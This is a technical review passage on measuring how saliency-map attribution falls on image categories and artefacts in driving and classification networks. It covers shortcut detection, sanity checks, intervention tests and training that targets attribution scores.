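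Comparisons within a row are safer because the method and masks stay the same. The finding about the rider's bicycle is the best supported, because Hoyer and colleagues compared the bicycle with what was near it and had tested their method on a case with a known answer. The comparison of TCP with DTCP would be nearly as well supported if both salient regions were the same size, which a top-k share with a fixed *k* would guarantee.

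The order of categories can be compared loosely. Cars, people and traffic lights most often rank first in the removal tests on Alpamayo 1. The proportions of vehicles, people and traffic lights also rise towards the point of human gaze, although people fill only a small part of the gaze maps overall and rank near the bottom. This partial agreement is weak evidence that the model uses the same things as human drivers, because one study measures where eyes point and the other measures how far a path moves. The sky seems to differ, since it disappears near the point of human gaze but receives some of Discrete-WAM's attention. It is unknown whether that planner uses the sky more than a human driver does, because its researchers never masked the sky by itself.

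## Can the measurement reveal reliance on backgrounds and artefacts?

Bach and colleagues compared the attribution inside and outside object boxes to measure how much two image classifiers relied on an object's surroundings. Such reliance may be justified, as when a driving network uses the buildings beside a road. But Bach and colleagues also found a classifier that recognised horses largely by a copyright tag, which is never a good reason to label an animal as a horse.

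### Objects and their surroundings

Their photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has twenty classes of object. One classifier was a neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that compares many small patches of a picture with a vocabulary of typical patches and averages the results over the whole picture. A linear classifier then uses this average, which includes background patches in the same way as object patches.

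The Fisher vector classifier generally had a higher outside-inside ratio, so it used more context. The table shows some of the classes that Bach and colleagues discuss. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above those that don't.

| Class | Context use, Fisher vectors | Context use, network | Average precision, Fisher vectors | Average precision, network |
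|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | High | Not singled out | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Aeroplane | High | Low | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| Chair | High | Not singled out | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| Sofa | High | Not singled out | 49.3% | 49.5% |
| Car | Low | Low | 81.0% | 86.3% |
| Sheep | Low | Low | 49.6% | 74.0% |

Water is a good clue to boats, and sky is a good clue to aeroplanes. Streets are a poor clue to cars because bicycles and motorbikes appear there too, and living rooms don't help distinguish chairs from sofas because both appear there.

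A low ratio doesn't mean that a classifier recognises the object sensibly. The Fisher vector classifier identified sheep mainly by the texture of their wool, which lies inside the box, and ignored their outline. Bach and colleagues suggest that the network did significantly better on the classes where it used the least context. The link is weak, since the network's lead was smaller for cars than for boats, where they describe the two classifiers as using roughly the same amount of context.

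For boats, the Fisher vector classifier put most of its relevance on the water below the hull, while the network put it on the boat. The same pattern appeared in maps averaged over many boat pictures. Bach and colleagues expect the Fisher vector classifier to do much worse on boats out of the water, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The copyright tag was in the bottom-left corner of some horse pictures. In one of them, the Fisher vector classifier put almost all its relevance there. When the researchers removed the tag, that classifier's map changed completely, but the network's map hardly changed. Average precision did not reveal this difference, because it was similar for both, at 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vectors and 81.6 per cent for the network.

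The outside-inside ratio could not have identified the tag, because it counts the tag together with the grass, the fence and everything else outside the box. In a close-up, the horse's box may include the corner containing the tag, in which case the tag counts as part of the horse.

Boxes can also hide reliance on context. Suppose an aeroplane fills 40 per cent of its box, and a classifier uses only the sky, with every sky pixel equally relevant. The outside-inside ratio would be infinite with an exact mask, but 1/0.6, or 1.67, with the box, because 60 per cent of the box is sky.

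The comparison between the two classifiers has a further weakness. The Fisher vector maps needed their own version of LRP, which spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, so some relevance may leak across the edge of the box. Bach and colleagues did check these maps by replacing patches with random ones, and the score fell faster when they started with the most relevant patches than when they chose patches at random.

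### Ink on photographs of skin

A mask for the artefact itself avoids the problem with the horse's tag. Pfau and colleagues did this for the ink doctors use to mark biopsy sites. Their dataset had 12,563 photographs of skin lesions, divided into six named diagnoses and an "other" class.

A segmentation network predicted the ink masks. It was trained on 300 masks made with simple colour rules, with a person picking the best of three for each image. Pfau and colleagues judged the network's masks to be as good as a human's for 95 per cent of images, but they had no hand-drawn masks to measure its errors against.

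They trained the same type of classifier on three selections of the photographs. In the full set, the proportion of images with ink ranged from 48 per cent for moles to 76 per cent for actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. In the "unbiased" set it was 66 per cent for every class, and in the "ink-only" set it was 100 per cent. The three classifiers had nearly the same ordinary test scores, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.757, 0.746 and 0.753.

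If ink is more common with some diagnoses, a classifier can learn to treat it as evidence for them, and the attribution density on ink should then vary between diagnoses. The variance between diagnoses was 0.007 for the classifier trained on the full set and 0.003 for the unbiased one, but this difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.33). The test appears to compare only seven class averages per classifier, so it could detect only a very large difference.

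The direction of the effect is also puzzling. In the classifier trained on the full set, melanoma consistently had high attribution on ink, yet only 58 per cent of melanoma images had ink, a below-average share. Based on frequency alone, ink should have counted slightly against melanoma. Pfau and colleagues suggest that the classifier confuses ink with dark pigment. The segmentation network could make the same mistake, since it learned from colour rules. If so, some of the "attribution on ink" would be attribution on the lesion.

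The result also depended on how they aggregated the maps. With Grad-CAM, both the density on ink and the ink's share of the top 2 per cent of pixels distinguished the full-set classifier from the others. With competitive gradient times input, in which the classes compete for each pixel, only the density did.

The same share worked best in a different test, which used attribution on ink to predict the classifier's mistakes. A score can therefore predict individual errors well but miss a difference in the training data. Pfau and colleagues had expected the choice of aggregation rule to make little difference, and they do not explain the disagreement.

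A simpler experiment, which replaced everything except the ink with a flat colour, gives stronger evidence. The full-set classifier kept its original diagnosis for 52 per cent of the images, while the unbiased classifier switched to "other" for 79 per cent. Some of the 52 per cent could be coincidence, because a classifier that gave every blanked image the same diagnosis would also match some of its original ones.

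### Named segments

Hinns and Martens' segment attribution tables score every named segment, so a reader can see whether an artefact scores higher than the features that should matter.

They tried the tables on the Biased Action Recognition dataset, in which each of six actions has a typical setting in the training photographs but not in the test photographs. In the training photographs, for example, climbers are on rock walls and divers are underwater. They trained one network on the training photographs alone, and a second, less biased network on those photographs and some of the test photographs, along with randomly cropped and flipped copies.

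For climbing, diving and fishing, the less biased network put more attribution on the person and generally less on rock, water and sea. Even so, the person ranked first in only one of the six rankings (three actions for each of two networks). The attribution shifted in the hoped-for direction, but the added photographs may not be the only cause, because cropping also changes how much background a network receives.

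They tested the measurement on a known artefact by putting a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs, then training a series of networks on photographs of horses and zebras with different proportions of the zebras watermarked. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15 per cent of the zebra photographs had one. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about 25 per cent had one, when accuracy on the watermarked and clean test sets still differed by only 3.6 percentage points.

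Above 25 per cent, the watermark's average rank rose only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the accuracy gap grew to 50 points, which means that the network used only the watermark. The rank therefore detected the problem early but was a poor measure of how serious it had become.

The signal probably doesn't come only from the watermark's sharp edges, because those edges were the same for every network and the rank depended on the training data. But the accuracy test was not very sensitive. A network that relied entirely on the watermark classified every watermarked test image correctly, so those images must all have been zebras. A watermark on a zebra can't cause an error if the network already recognises zebras by their stripes. Putting watermarks on horses would probably have revealed the problem earlier.

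### Segmentation without a fixed list of labels

A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes can't find a watermark, because Cityscapes has no watermark class. An open-vocabulary network, such as the DINO-X network that Hinns and Martens used, isn't limited to a fixed list of classes, so it can find hooves in one study and fire hoses in another.

This flexibility introduces new errors, since the network can miss an object, give it the wrong name, or outline a whole animal when prompted for its ears. Hinns and Martens tried to limit these errors by removing names that were too abstract or hard to detect. Their masks may also overlap, so attribution on a dog's eyes can count towards its head.

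Errors in the masks can make different attribution methods seem to agree. Hinns and Martens compared six methods on photographs of Chihuahuas and got similar rankings, but they warn that the agreement can be misleading. All six used the same masks, and any segment the network failed to find ranked last under every method.

The list of category names still limits the measurement when nobody suspects an artefact. In the watermark experiment, the researchers replaced "neck" with "watermark" because they knew the watermark was there. Without that change, the attribution on the watermark would have fallen outside every named segment. The attribution density of the unlabelled pixels is therefore worth reporting too, and a high value is a reason to inspect the images that produced it.

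Another approach, Spectral Relevance Analysis, groups similar attribution maps without using category names. It works well for a tag that is always in the same corner, but Hinns and Martens point out that a watermark that moves between corners would probably be split across several groups.

### Comparing the rankings of several networks

Some shortcuts have no obvious name. A network can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and if a disease is more common in one sex in the training data, the network may use sex to predict the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for detecting such shortcuts.

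OSCAR compares the network under test with a reference network, trained for the same task on data in which the suspected attribute is balanced, and an attribute network, trained to predict that attribute. If the network under test uses the attribute as a shortcut, its ranking of image regions should resemble the attribute network's ranking more than the reference network's ranking would explain.

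The regions don't need names. Achara and colleagues used square grids, irregular patches that follow the edges in an average picture, and an atlas of 95 brain regions. For each network, they averaged the attribution in every region, ranked the regions within each picture, and took each region's median rank over the test set. They then calculated a partial correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TR}\,r_{AR}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TR}^2)(1 - r_{AR}^2)}}$$

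Here *r<sub>TA</sub>* is the correlation between the rankings of the tested network and the attribute network, and *R* stands for the reference network. If the tested and attribute rankings each have a correlation of 0.5 with the reference ranking and 0.25 with each other, the partial correlation is zero, because the reference accounts for all their agreement. If their correlation is 0.8 instead, the partial correlation is 0.73.

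The experiments used deliberately biased training sets. In one, all but 50 of 10,000 portraits showed either a blonde woman or a man who was not blond, and the task was to recognise blond hair. In another, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was almost perfectly linked to sex. The table gives the range of partial correlations for the different grids and patches.

| Task | Suspected attribute | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
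|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in portraits | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Pleural effusion in chest X-rays | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Alzheimer's disease in brain scans | Sex | 0.89 (brain atlas) | Not tested |

The correlations fell as the researchers added examples that broke the link. This is the most useful result because it shows that the score isn't high for every network. A common alternative is to check whether a simple classifier can predict the attribute from the network's internal features, but features can contain information that the network doesn't use for its answer. For the ResNet-50 portrait networks, that check gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 with the most biased data and 0.97 with balanced data, so it hardly distinguished the two cases.

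As the bias weakened, the partial correlation became negative for portraits but mostly moved towards zero for X-rays. Achara and colleagues take this as a sign that the gender cues are localised in faces and more diffuse in X-rays. Another possible reason for caution is that the tested network should become more like the reference as the training data become more balanced. If *r<sub>TR</sub>* is 0.99, only 2 per cent of the variance in the tested network's ranking is left to explain, and the partial correlation describes the pattern in that remainder but not its size.

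The significance test is probably too lenient as well. It shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but for pictures of this size a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map usually has only 49 computed values, fewer than the number of regions. Shifting the map instead would give a fairer null distribution.

They also used the results to reduce the bias, by weakening the regions linked to the attribute inside the network and strengthening those linked to the task. On the portraits, ResNet-50's accuracy for the group it handled worst rose from 21 to 75 per cent. When they moved the same weights to random places, the average was 21 per cent, which is good evidence that those regions mattered. The effect on X-rays was small. ResNet-50 rose from 26 to 30 per cent, and Inception-v3 fell slightly.

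OSCAR needs images that line up with one another, as cropped faces and registered brain scans do, so it would be unlikely to find a watermark whose position varies from image to image. It also needs a label for the suspected attribute, so the user has to know what the shortcut might be, though not where it appears.

### False alarms

A map can highlight an artefact that the network ignores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using a hospital tag pasted onto medical images and a similar setup for dog photographs. They trained some networks to rely on the tag. Adding the tag to a picture made these networks switch to the associated class more than 85 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for normal networks.

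They compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

| Method | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, ignores tag | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
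| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the scores are nearly the same whether or not the network uses the tag. The plain gradient even matches the ideal map better when the network ignores the tag. Someone who saw only a normal network's map might well conclude that the network relied on the tag.

The size of the problem is uncertain because the similarity measure is poor. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) applied it to invented maps of simple shapes with a stripe as the artefact. A perfect map scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. The attribution density inside the tag's mask would be easier to interpret.

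Any score needs a comparison network. Suppose we suspect that a network relies on a hospital tag, and the tag has a lift of 8 in that network. If a network trained without tags has a lift of 6 on the same pictures, most of the 8 probably comes from the tag's sharp edges and high contrast. If the second network has a lift of 1, we have much better reason for our suspicion. Pfau and colleagues, Hinns and Martens, and Achara and colleagues all used comparison networks, and most of what their scores establish depends on those networks.

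Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the saliency map on pictures that contain the suspected artefact, and for the class associated with it. A map for another class, or for a picture without the artefact, may show nothing unusual even if the model relies on the artefact.

They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. For networks that relied on an artefact, the median answer was 3 out of 5 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 among those who saw only predictions. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network, even when the researchers had warned them about possible artefacts. People judged these maps by eye, so the result doesn't show that scores based on masks would fail in the same way.

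### Artefacts that no mask can isolate

A mask can't reveal reliance on an artefact that is missing from the picture. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on car pictures with a small white marker in the top-left corner and cat pictures without one. On test pictures with no marker, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map was in that corner 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a gradient map.

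The textbook concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector. The result makes sense if the network uses an empty corner as information. But a segmentation network would find no marker in these pictures, so a table of named segments would have no row for it. Treating the corner itself as a category would work, but only because the marker was always in the same place.

Other artefacts affect every pixel. Adebayo and colleagues mention an earlier finding that a hip-fracture network relied on the type of scanner, which has no outline in the image. In their own experiments, attribution methods did poorly at revealing reliance on a blurred background. They note that segmenting the image could isolate a tag but not the blur. A mask of the background would cover the right pixels, but attribution there could come from the blur or from the objects in the background.

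A colour cast shows how misleading the scores can be. Suppose one camera gives its pictures a blue tint, and a network's output is just the average blue value *b<sub>p</sub>* over all *N* pixels:

$$f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p b_p$$

Suppose a network outputs the mean of the blue values *b<sub>p</sub>* over an image's *N* pixels. The gradient is 1/*N* at every pixel, so the gradient map is uniform and every category has a lift (its share of the saliency divided by its share of the area) of 1. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel *b<sub>p</sub>*/*N*. If the sky covers 10 per cent of the picture and has a blue value of 0.9, while everything else has 0.3, the sky's share of the saliency is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 25 per cent, and its lift is 2.5. A reader would conclude that the network relies on the sky, although the same blue value on the road would affect the output just as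 much per pixel.

The maps may still contain traces of such an artefact. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks on pictures of simple shapes in which one class had noise over the whole image, and another 100 without this link. They trained a classifier to tell from a single attribution map which kind of network had produced it. The classifier was right for 72 per cent of maps from networks it had not seen, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the artefact was a small square in the corner instead of noise, accuracy was 80 per cent.

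So attribution maps can carry information about an artefact that has no region of its own, even though people often can't see it. But the classifier needed 140 networks to learn from, half of them trained with the same artefact, so it could not have found an artefact nobody had thought of. It may also have detected other effects of training on noisy pictures, not only the network's reliance on the noise.

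## Does a high share show that the model uses the category?

Suppose cars cover 7 per cent of the pixels in a set of driving pictures and receive 2 per cent of a steering network's attribution. The network may ignore cars, or it may use them while the attribution method assigns the credit to other pixels. The masks may also be wrong, for example because the segmentation network missed distant cars that affected the steering. Any of these could produce the 2 per cent figure, and collecting more pictures would make the figure more precise without showing which explanation is right.

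A high share also has several possible explanations. If 20 per cent of the saliency falls on cars, the network may use them, the saliency method may give higher values to sharp outlines, or the car masks may include a strip of road under the bumpers. Null maps and benchmarks with known answers make some of these explanations less likely, but they can't show whether this network uses the cars in these images.

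### A location is not a feature

Even a faithful map with perfect masks shows only where the influential pixels are. Three steering networks could each have 60 per cent of their attribution on the road, with one following the lane markings, another the shadow that a guardrail casts on the asphalt, and the third the line where the asphalt meets the grass. The share would not distinguish them, even though the network that follows the shadow would fail on a cloudy day.

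Finer categories would help only with the lane markings, because neither CARLA nor Cityscapes has a class for shadows, and the edge of the road is a boundary between two classes. The shadow under a car is labelled as road, so a network that detects cars by their shadows could have a high share on road and a low share on cars.

A patch of road also has a colour, a texture and a position, and its attribution score doesn't separate them. To find out which one matters, we have to change one and leave the others alone, for example by painting over the lane markings in the colour of the asphalt.

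### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map can't show what a network has learned if destroying the learned weights leaves the map unchanged. In their first test, they replaced the weights with random ones, working from the output down to the input. In their second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

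The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but only when the scores kept their signs. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is random. This is a problem for category shares, because researchers often compute them from absolute or squared scores.

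It would be more useful to compare the shares themselves, using the randomised network's map as a null map. Two maps can differ at every pixel and still have the same shares, for example if one is made by shuffling the other's scores within each category.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the pictures. An ImageNet photograph usually has one object in the middle. A trained network and a random one may both respond to that object, so their maps could look alike even if both are correct. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks where the maps should differ. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both halves. This was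 true for both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, so both methods passed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems. The first is that noise passes easily. A common measure of similarity between maps *A* and *B*, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

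where *σ<sub>AB</sub>* is the covariance of the two maps, *σ<sub>A</sub>*² and *σ<sub>B</sub>*² are their variances, and *C*<sub>2</sub> is a constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero, so they score as very different, which is what the test rewards. Gradient maps resemble noise, which helps them pass. When the researchers covered regions of the picture instead, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

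The second problem is that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no output computed from them can depend on it, so a faithful map must give it a low score before and after randomisation. In a VGG-16 with random weights above layer 12, LRP still marked a lake surface and some grass as irrelevant.

Smooth sky would probably behave like the lake. If its share stays low after the weights are randomised, that isn't evidence against the attribution method or evidence that the network learned to ignore the sky. Passing the test is also only weak evidence that a method is accurate. Trędowicz and colleagues found that random weights substantially changed the maps from all the video methods they compared, although the location of the attribution differed widely between methods.

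### Changing the picture

We can test reliance on a category directly by changing the category and measuring how much the output changes. Over *I* pictures, the average effect is

$$E_c = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\left|f(x_i) - f(x_i^{\setminus c})\right|$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>∖*c*</sup> is picture *i* after the edit to category *c*. The absolute value keeps left and right turns from cancelling.

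The PilotNet sliding test was an early intervention of this kind, though it used regions from the saliency map instead of named categories. Moving the widened salient region changed the steering nearly as much as moving the whole picture, and moving the background changed it much less. Bojarski and colleagues also varied the distance, and the median change in steering grew in proportion to how far the salient region moved.

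Sliding the whole picture was a good comparison because it showed how large the response could be. But the test didn't control for area, and the paper doesn't report how much of the picture the widened region covered. Sliding a smooth surface such as clear sky by ten pixels also barely changes the image, so the background's weak effect could partly reflect a lack of texture. The test measures only whether position matters, which suits steering but would miss a network's response to the colour of a traffic light.

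For named categories of unequal size, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose the edit and the output before looking at any results.
2. Edit the whole category in each picture that contains it, and record the change in the output.
3. Move the mask to several other places in the same picture, where it covers none of the category. Make the same edit there and average the changes.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first. Average the difference over pictures, and resample whole drives to get a confidence interval.

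Here is what the results might look like for the invented street scene of 1,000 pixels:

| Category | Pixels | Attribution share | Change in angle after the edit | Change after editing an equal area elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100 | 0.20 | 2.0° | 0.6° | 1.4° |
| Sky | 80 | 0.12 | 0.5° | 0.5° | 0° |
| Traffic sign | 20 | 0.03 | 0.4° | 0.1° | 0.3° |

The sky has a lift of 1.5, but editing it has no more effect than editing other pixels. Editing the sign has about as much effect per pixel as editing the car.

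The road is missing because it fills 400 pixels, and an equal area elsewhere would cover two thirds of the remaining pixels, including much of the car. For large categories, editing patches of one fixed size, say 20 pixels, drawn from each category in turn, works better. The edits should also change the pixel values by similar amounts, and the average pixel change should be reported beside each result.

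Comparing the effect with the share narrows down the explanations:

| Share | Effect of the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Small | The network makes little use of the category, or has a substitute for it |
| Low | Large | The map or the mask is wrong |
| High | Small | The map overstates the category, or the network has a substitute for it |
| High | Large | The network uses something in the category |

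A driving network may be able to steer by either the lane markings or the kerb, in which case removing only one may not change its steering. Removing both would show that it needs at least one of them.

In the second row, correcting the masks by hand in a few dozen pictures and recomputing the share would help show whether the map or the masks are wrong. The first row can be misleading because if the masks miss distant cars, an edit that uses those masks misses them too. The share and the effect can then both be low even for a network that depends on distant cars.

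### Are edited pictures a fair test?

A network that was never trained on pictures with blanked-out patches may react to the blank patch itself rather than to the loss of what was there. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) provide figures in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* that help estimate the size of this effect. They further trained existing ImageNet classifiers on pictures, half of which had one randomly chosen patch blanked out.

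| ResNet-50 accuracy | Before the extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intact pictures | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Most damaging patches blanked | 41.9% | 54.0% |
| Loss from blanking | 34.2 points | 22.9 points |

Extra training on images with blank patches removed about a third of the original loss. This is a rough estimate of how much of the loss came from the patches being unfamiliar, since the training may also have taught the network to use more of the picture.

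Extra training of this kind is one reply to the objection. It lets us compare every attribution method on a single network, but that network differs somewhat from the one we set out to explain.

Inpainting fills the hole with plausible content, as Panda and colleagues did when they removed objects from street scenes. The picture looks more normal, but the measured effect depends on what fills the hole. Replacing a building with trees, for example, compares the building with trees rather than with nothing.

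In a simulator, we can delete the car before rendering the picture, which also removes its shadow and reflections without needing a mask. The result is an ordinary picture of an empty road. This is the cleanest edit, but it works only if the network can drive on rendered pictures.

Another approach, ROAR, removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and retrains the network. The new network has learned to handle missing pixels, but each attribution method is then tested on a different network, as Hesse and colleagues point out. Retraining also tests whether a network needs the removed information rather than whether the original network used it. A new network may drive well without lane markings even if the original relied on them.

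The shape of the hole causes a further problem, because a car-shaped blank still reveals that a car was there. Hesse and colleagues measure this leak by the mutual information between the class *C* and the mask *M*,

$$I(C;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero if the mask's shape doesn't depend on the class. They conclude that masks based on segmentation are unsuitable for deletion tests, which is awkward when the categories are segmentation masks. We can get around this by blanking the cells of a fixed grid one at a time and then sorting the cells by the category that fills most of each one. A method called ROAD, which *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses, fills the gap with noisy linear estimates of the missing pixels, so that the outline gives less away.

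### Do better-placed maps match the interventions better?

Hesse and colleagues divided each picture into equal patches, summed the attribution in each, and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the drops in the class score when they blanked each patch. Across 23 methods, signed attributions often matched the drops better than their absolute values did. So although absolute values are convenient for calculating shares, they may be worse at predicting how removing a region changes the model's output, at least in classifiers.

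The share can go up without any clear improvement in faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to name the type of brain tumour in 3,064 scan slices from 233 patients. One version had an extra training term that made flipping or cropping a picture flip or crop its Grad-CAM map in the same way. The training didn't use the tumour masks.

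| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution share on the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last three rows are intervention scores. Deletion removes pixels from the most to the least salient and averages the class probability as it goes, while insertion restores them in the same order. One score improved, one got worse and one didn't change. The differences of 0.05 are no larger than the spread between the five test groups (a standard deviation of about 0.07), so the study could have missed a small gain in faithfulness. The rise in the share was large compared with its spread.

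Only 3 per cent of the ordinary network's attribution fell on pituitary tumours, yet their deletion score was excellent, at 0.07, compared with 0.69 for meningiomas. The map may have highlighted real evidence outside the tumour. Akter and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other parts of the scan. But the insertion scores were 0.43 for pituitary tumours and 0.96 for meningiomas, so the probability of "meningioma" was high with almost any amount of the picture missing. This suggests that the network may simply classify a mostly blank picture as a meningioma. Editing an equal area elsewhere would help separate these explanations.

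Sakib and colleagues built the intervention into the map itself. Their **dual-evidence attribution** (March 2026) explains segmentation networks by combining a gradient map *A<sub>g</sub>* with a map *A<sub>r</sub>*, which they make by covering one grid square at a time. Both run from 0 to 1:

$$A = \alpha A_g (1 + \beta A_r) + (1 - \alpha) A_r$$

With the paper's settings of α = 0.65 and β = 0.35, a pixel with a gradient score of 0.8 and a covering score of 0.5 gets 0.79. It would get 0.52 from the gradient score alone and 0.18 from the covering score alone, so the gradient score still contributes most of the result.

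Sakib and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs, SBD and PASCAL VOC. When they covered the top fifth of the pixels inside the object, the object's score fell further with the combined map than with the better of the two gradient methods in all 11 runs on SBD and all 6 on VOC. However, the combined map shares the covering method's built-in advantage on this test. On SBD, restoring the top pixels to a blank picture (insertion) gave the opposite order. The score rose by 0.28 and 0.23 with the two gradient methods, 0.11 with the combined map and 0.10 with the covering map. They attribute this to insertion favouring broader maps.

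Relative changes in the score can be misleading. In their results for one network and one gradient method, covering the top pixels *outside* the object changed the object's score by an average of about 2.6 times its original value. The score is an average probability, so it can't fall by more than 100 per cent. It must have risen steeply in some pictures, most likely ones where it started near zero. Measuring absolute changes avoids this problem.

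### Training a network to raise the score

To get a network to use cars and lane markings, we can reward it during training for putting its attribution on them. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) did this in the CARLA simulator with CIL++, a network that turns three camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command into steering and acceleration. It used masks that covered vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within 20 or 40 metres. An extra loss term penalised the difference between these masks and the attention weights in the last transformer layer.

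| Training data | Attention term | Routes completed | Driving score | Infraction score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | No | 41% | 60 | 0.77 |
| 14 hours | Yes | 79% | 86 | 0.92 |
| 55 hours | No | 70% | 36 | 0.51 |
| 55 hours | Yes | 73% | 58 | 0.70 |

(The two halves of the table come from different towns and tests.)

The driving improved, most when data were scarce. With four hours of data, the success rate rose from 16 to 65 per cent. The network also performed better in new weather. After training on two kinds of weather, it did about as well as the ordinary version did after training on four. It still completed 71 per cent of the routes in the 14-hour test when realistic errors were added to the masks.

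But better driving doesn't show that the network relies on the masked categories in the way its attention suggests. The masks give the network extra information about where cars and lanes are, and learning to predict them could improve its features generally. The image patches also exchange information in the three layers before the last, so attention to a patch that shows a car can bring in information about the sky. Porres and colleagues didn't edit the categories to see whether the steering changed.

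The model with the attention term was compared with a version that multiplies the camera picture by a predicted mask. Where the mask is zero, the network receives nothing, so it can't use the sky there, whatever its attention looks like. The masked version completed 66 per cent of the routes in the 14-hour test, compared with 79 per cent for the model with the attention term, but it is much easier to establish that the masked version relies on the regions the mask keeps.

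Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, train on masks more directly. They add the Grad-CAM density outside the mask to the quantity that training minimises and subtract the density inside it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(d_{\text{out}} - d_{\text{in}})$$

On new photographs of pets, the IoU between the map and the mask was 67 per cent for a ResNet-18 and 2.5 per cent for a network guided by rough regions from CLIP, a general model of images and text. Hundal and colleagues also report a gain of more than 35 per cent in faithfulness over recent work, and better or similar task performance in 18 classification settings and four environments based on the game Doom.

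An IoU of 67 per cent would normally be impressive, but this network was trained to produce it, and it could have done so without changing what its predictions depend on. Suppose a classifier learns a feature map *B* that is 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere, and adds its average *b*, with the same weight *w*, to the score of every class. If *e<sub>c</sub>* is the rest of the score for class *c*, the probability is

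$$\frac{\exp(e_c + wb)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j + wb)} = \frac{\exp(e_c)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

The new term cancels in the softmax, so every prediction stays the same. But Grad-CAM uses the class score before the softmax, so its map gains a bright patch in the shape of the animal. If *w* is large, almost all the attribution lies inside the mask, even if the network distinguishes breeds by the furniture behind them. Covering the animal would also lower the raw class score, which would seem to confirm the map. Measuring the effect on the probability instead would avoid this mistake.

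There is no evidence that Hundal and colleagues' networks do this, and the reported gain in faithfulness would be surprising if they did nothing else. But the example shows why the score loses its value as evidence. A high share on cars is informative in an ordinary network because training didn't directly push it up. If the network was trained to raise that share, we should expect a high value whether or not it depends on cars.

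Measuring with a different attribution method is a better check, though the gains may not carry over to it. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes a training term based on an attribution method that searches for important regions. Localisation improved most when measured with that same method. Results with a gradient-based method were mixed. On the larger of two vision transformers, localisation measured this way was slightly worse than with the consistency training that Akter and colleagues studied.

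Interventions give better evidence still, provided that training didn't also reward the model's response to them. *Saliency-R1* (2026) trains a vision-language model with a reward for saliency that matches the relevant part of the picture, then adds random noise to either the foreground or the background of test pictures. Compared with the original model, the trained one lost more accuracy with noise in the foreground and less with noise in the background. The noise and the regions were the same for both models, so differences in area can't explain the result. This is reasonable evidence that the training changed what the model relies on, which its saliency maps alone could not have shown.
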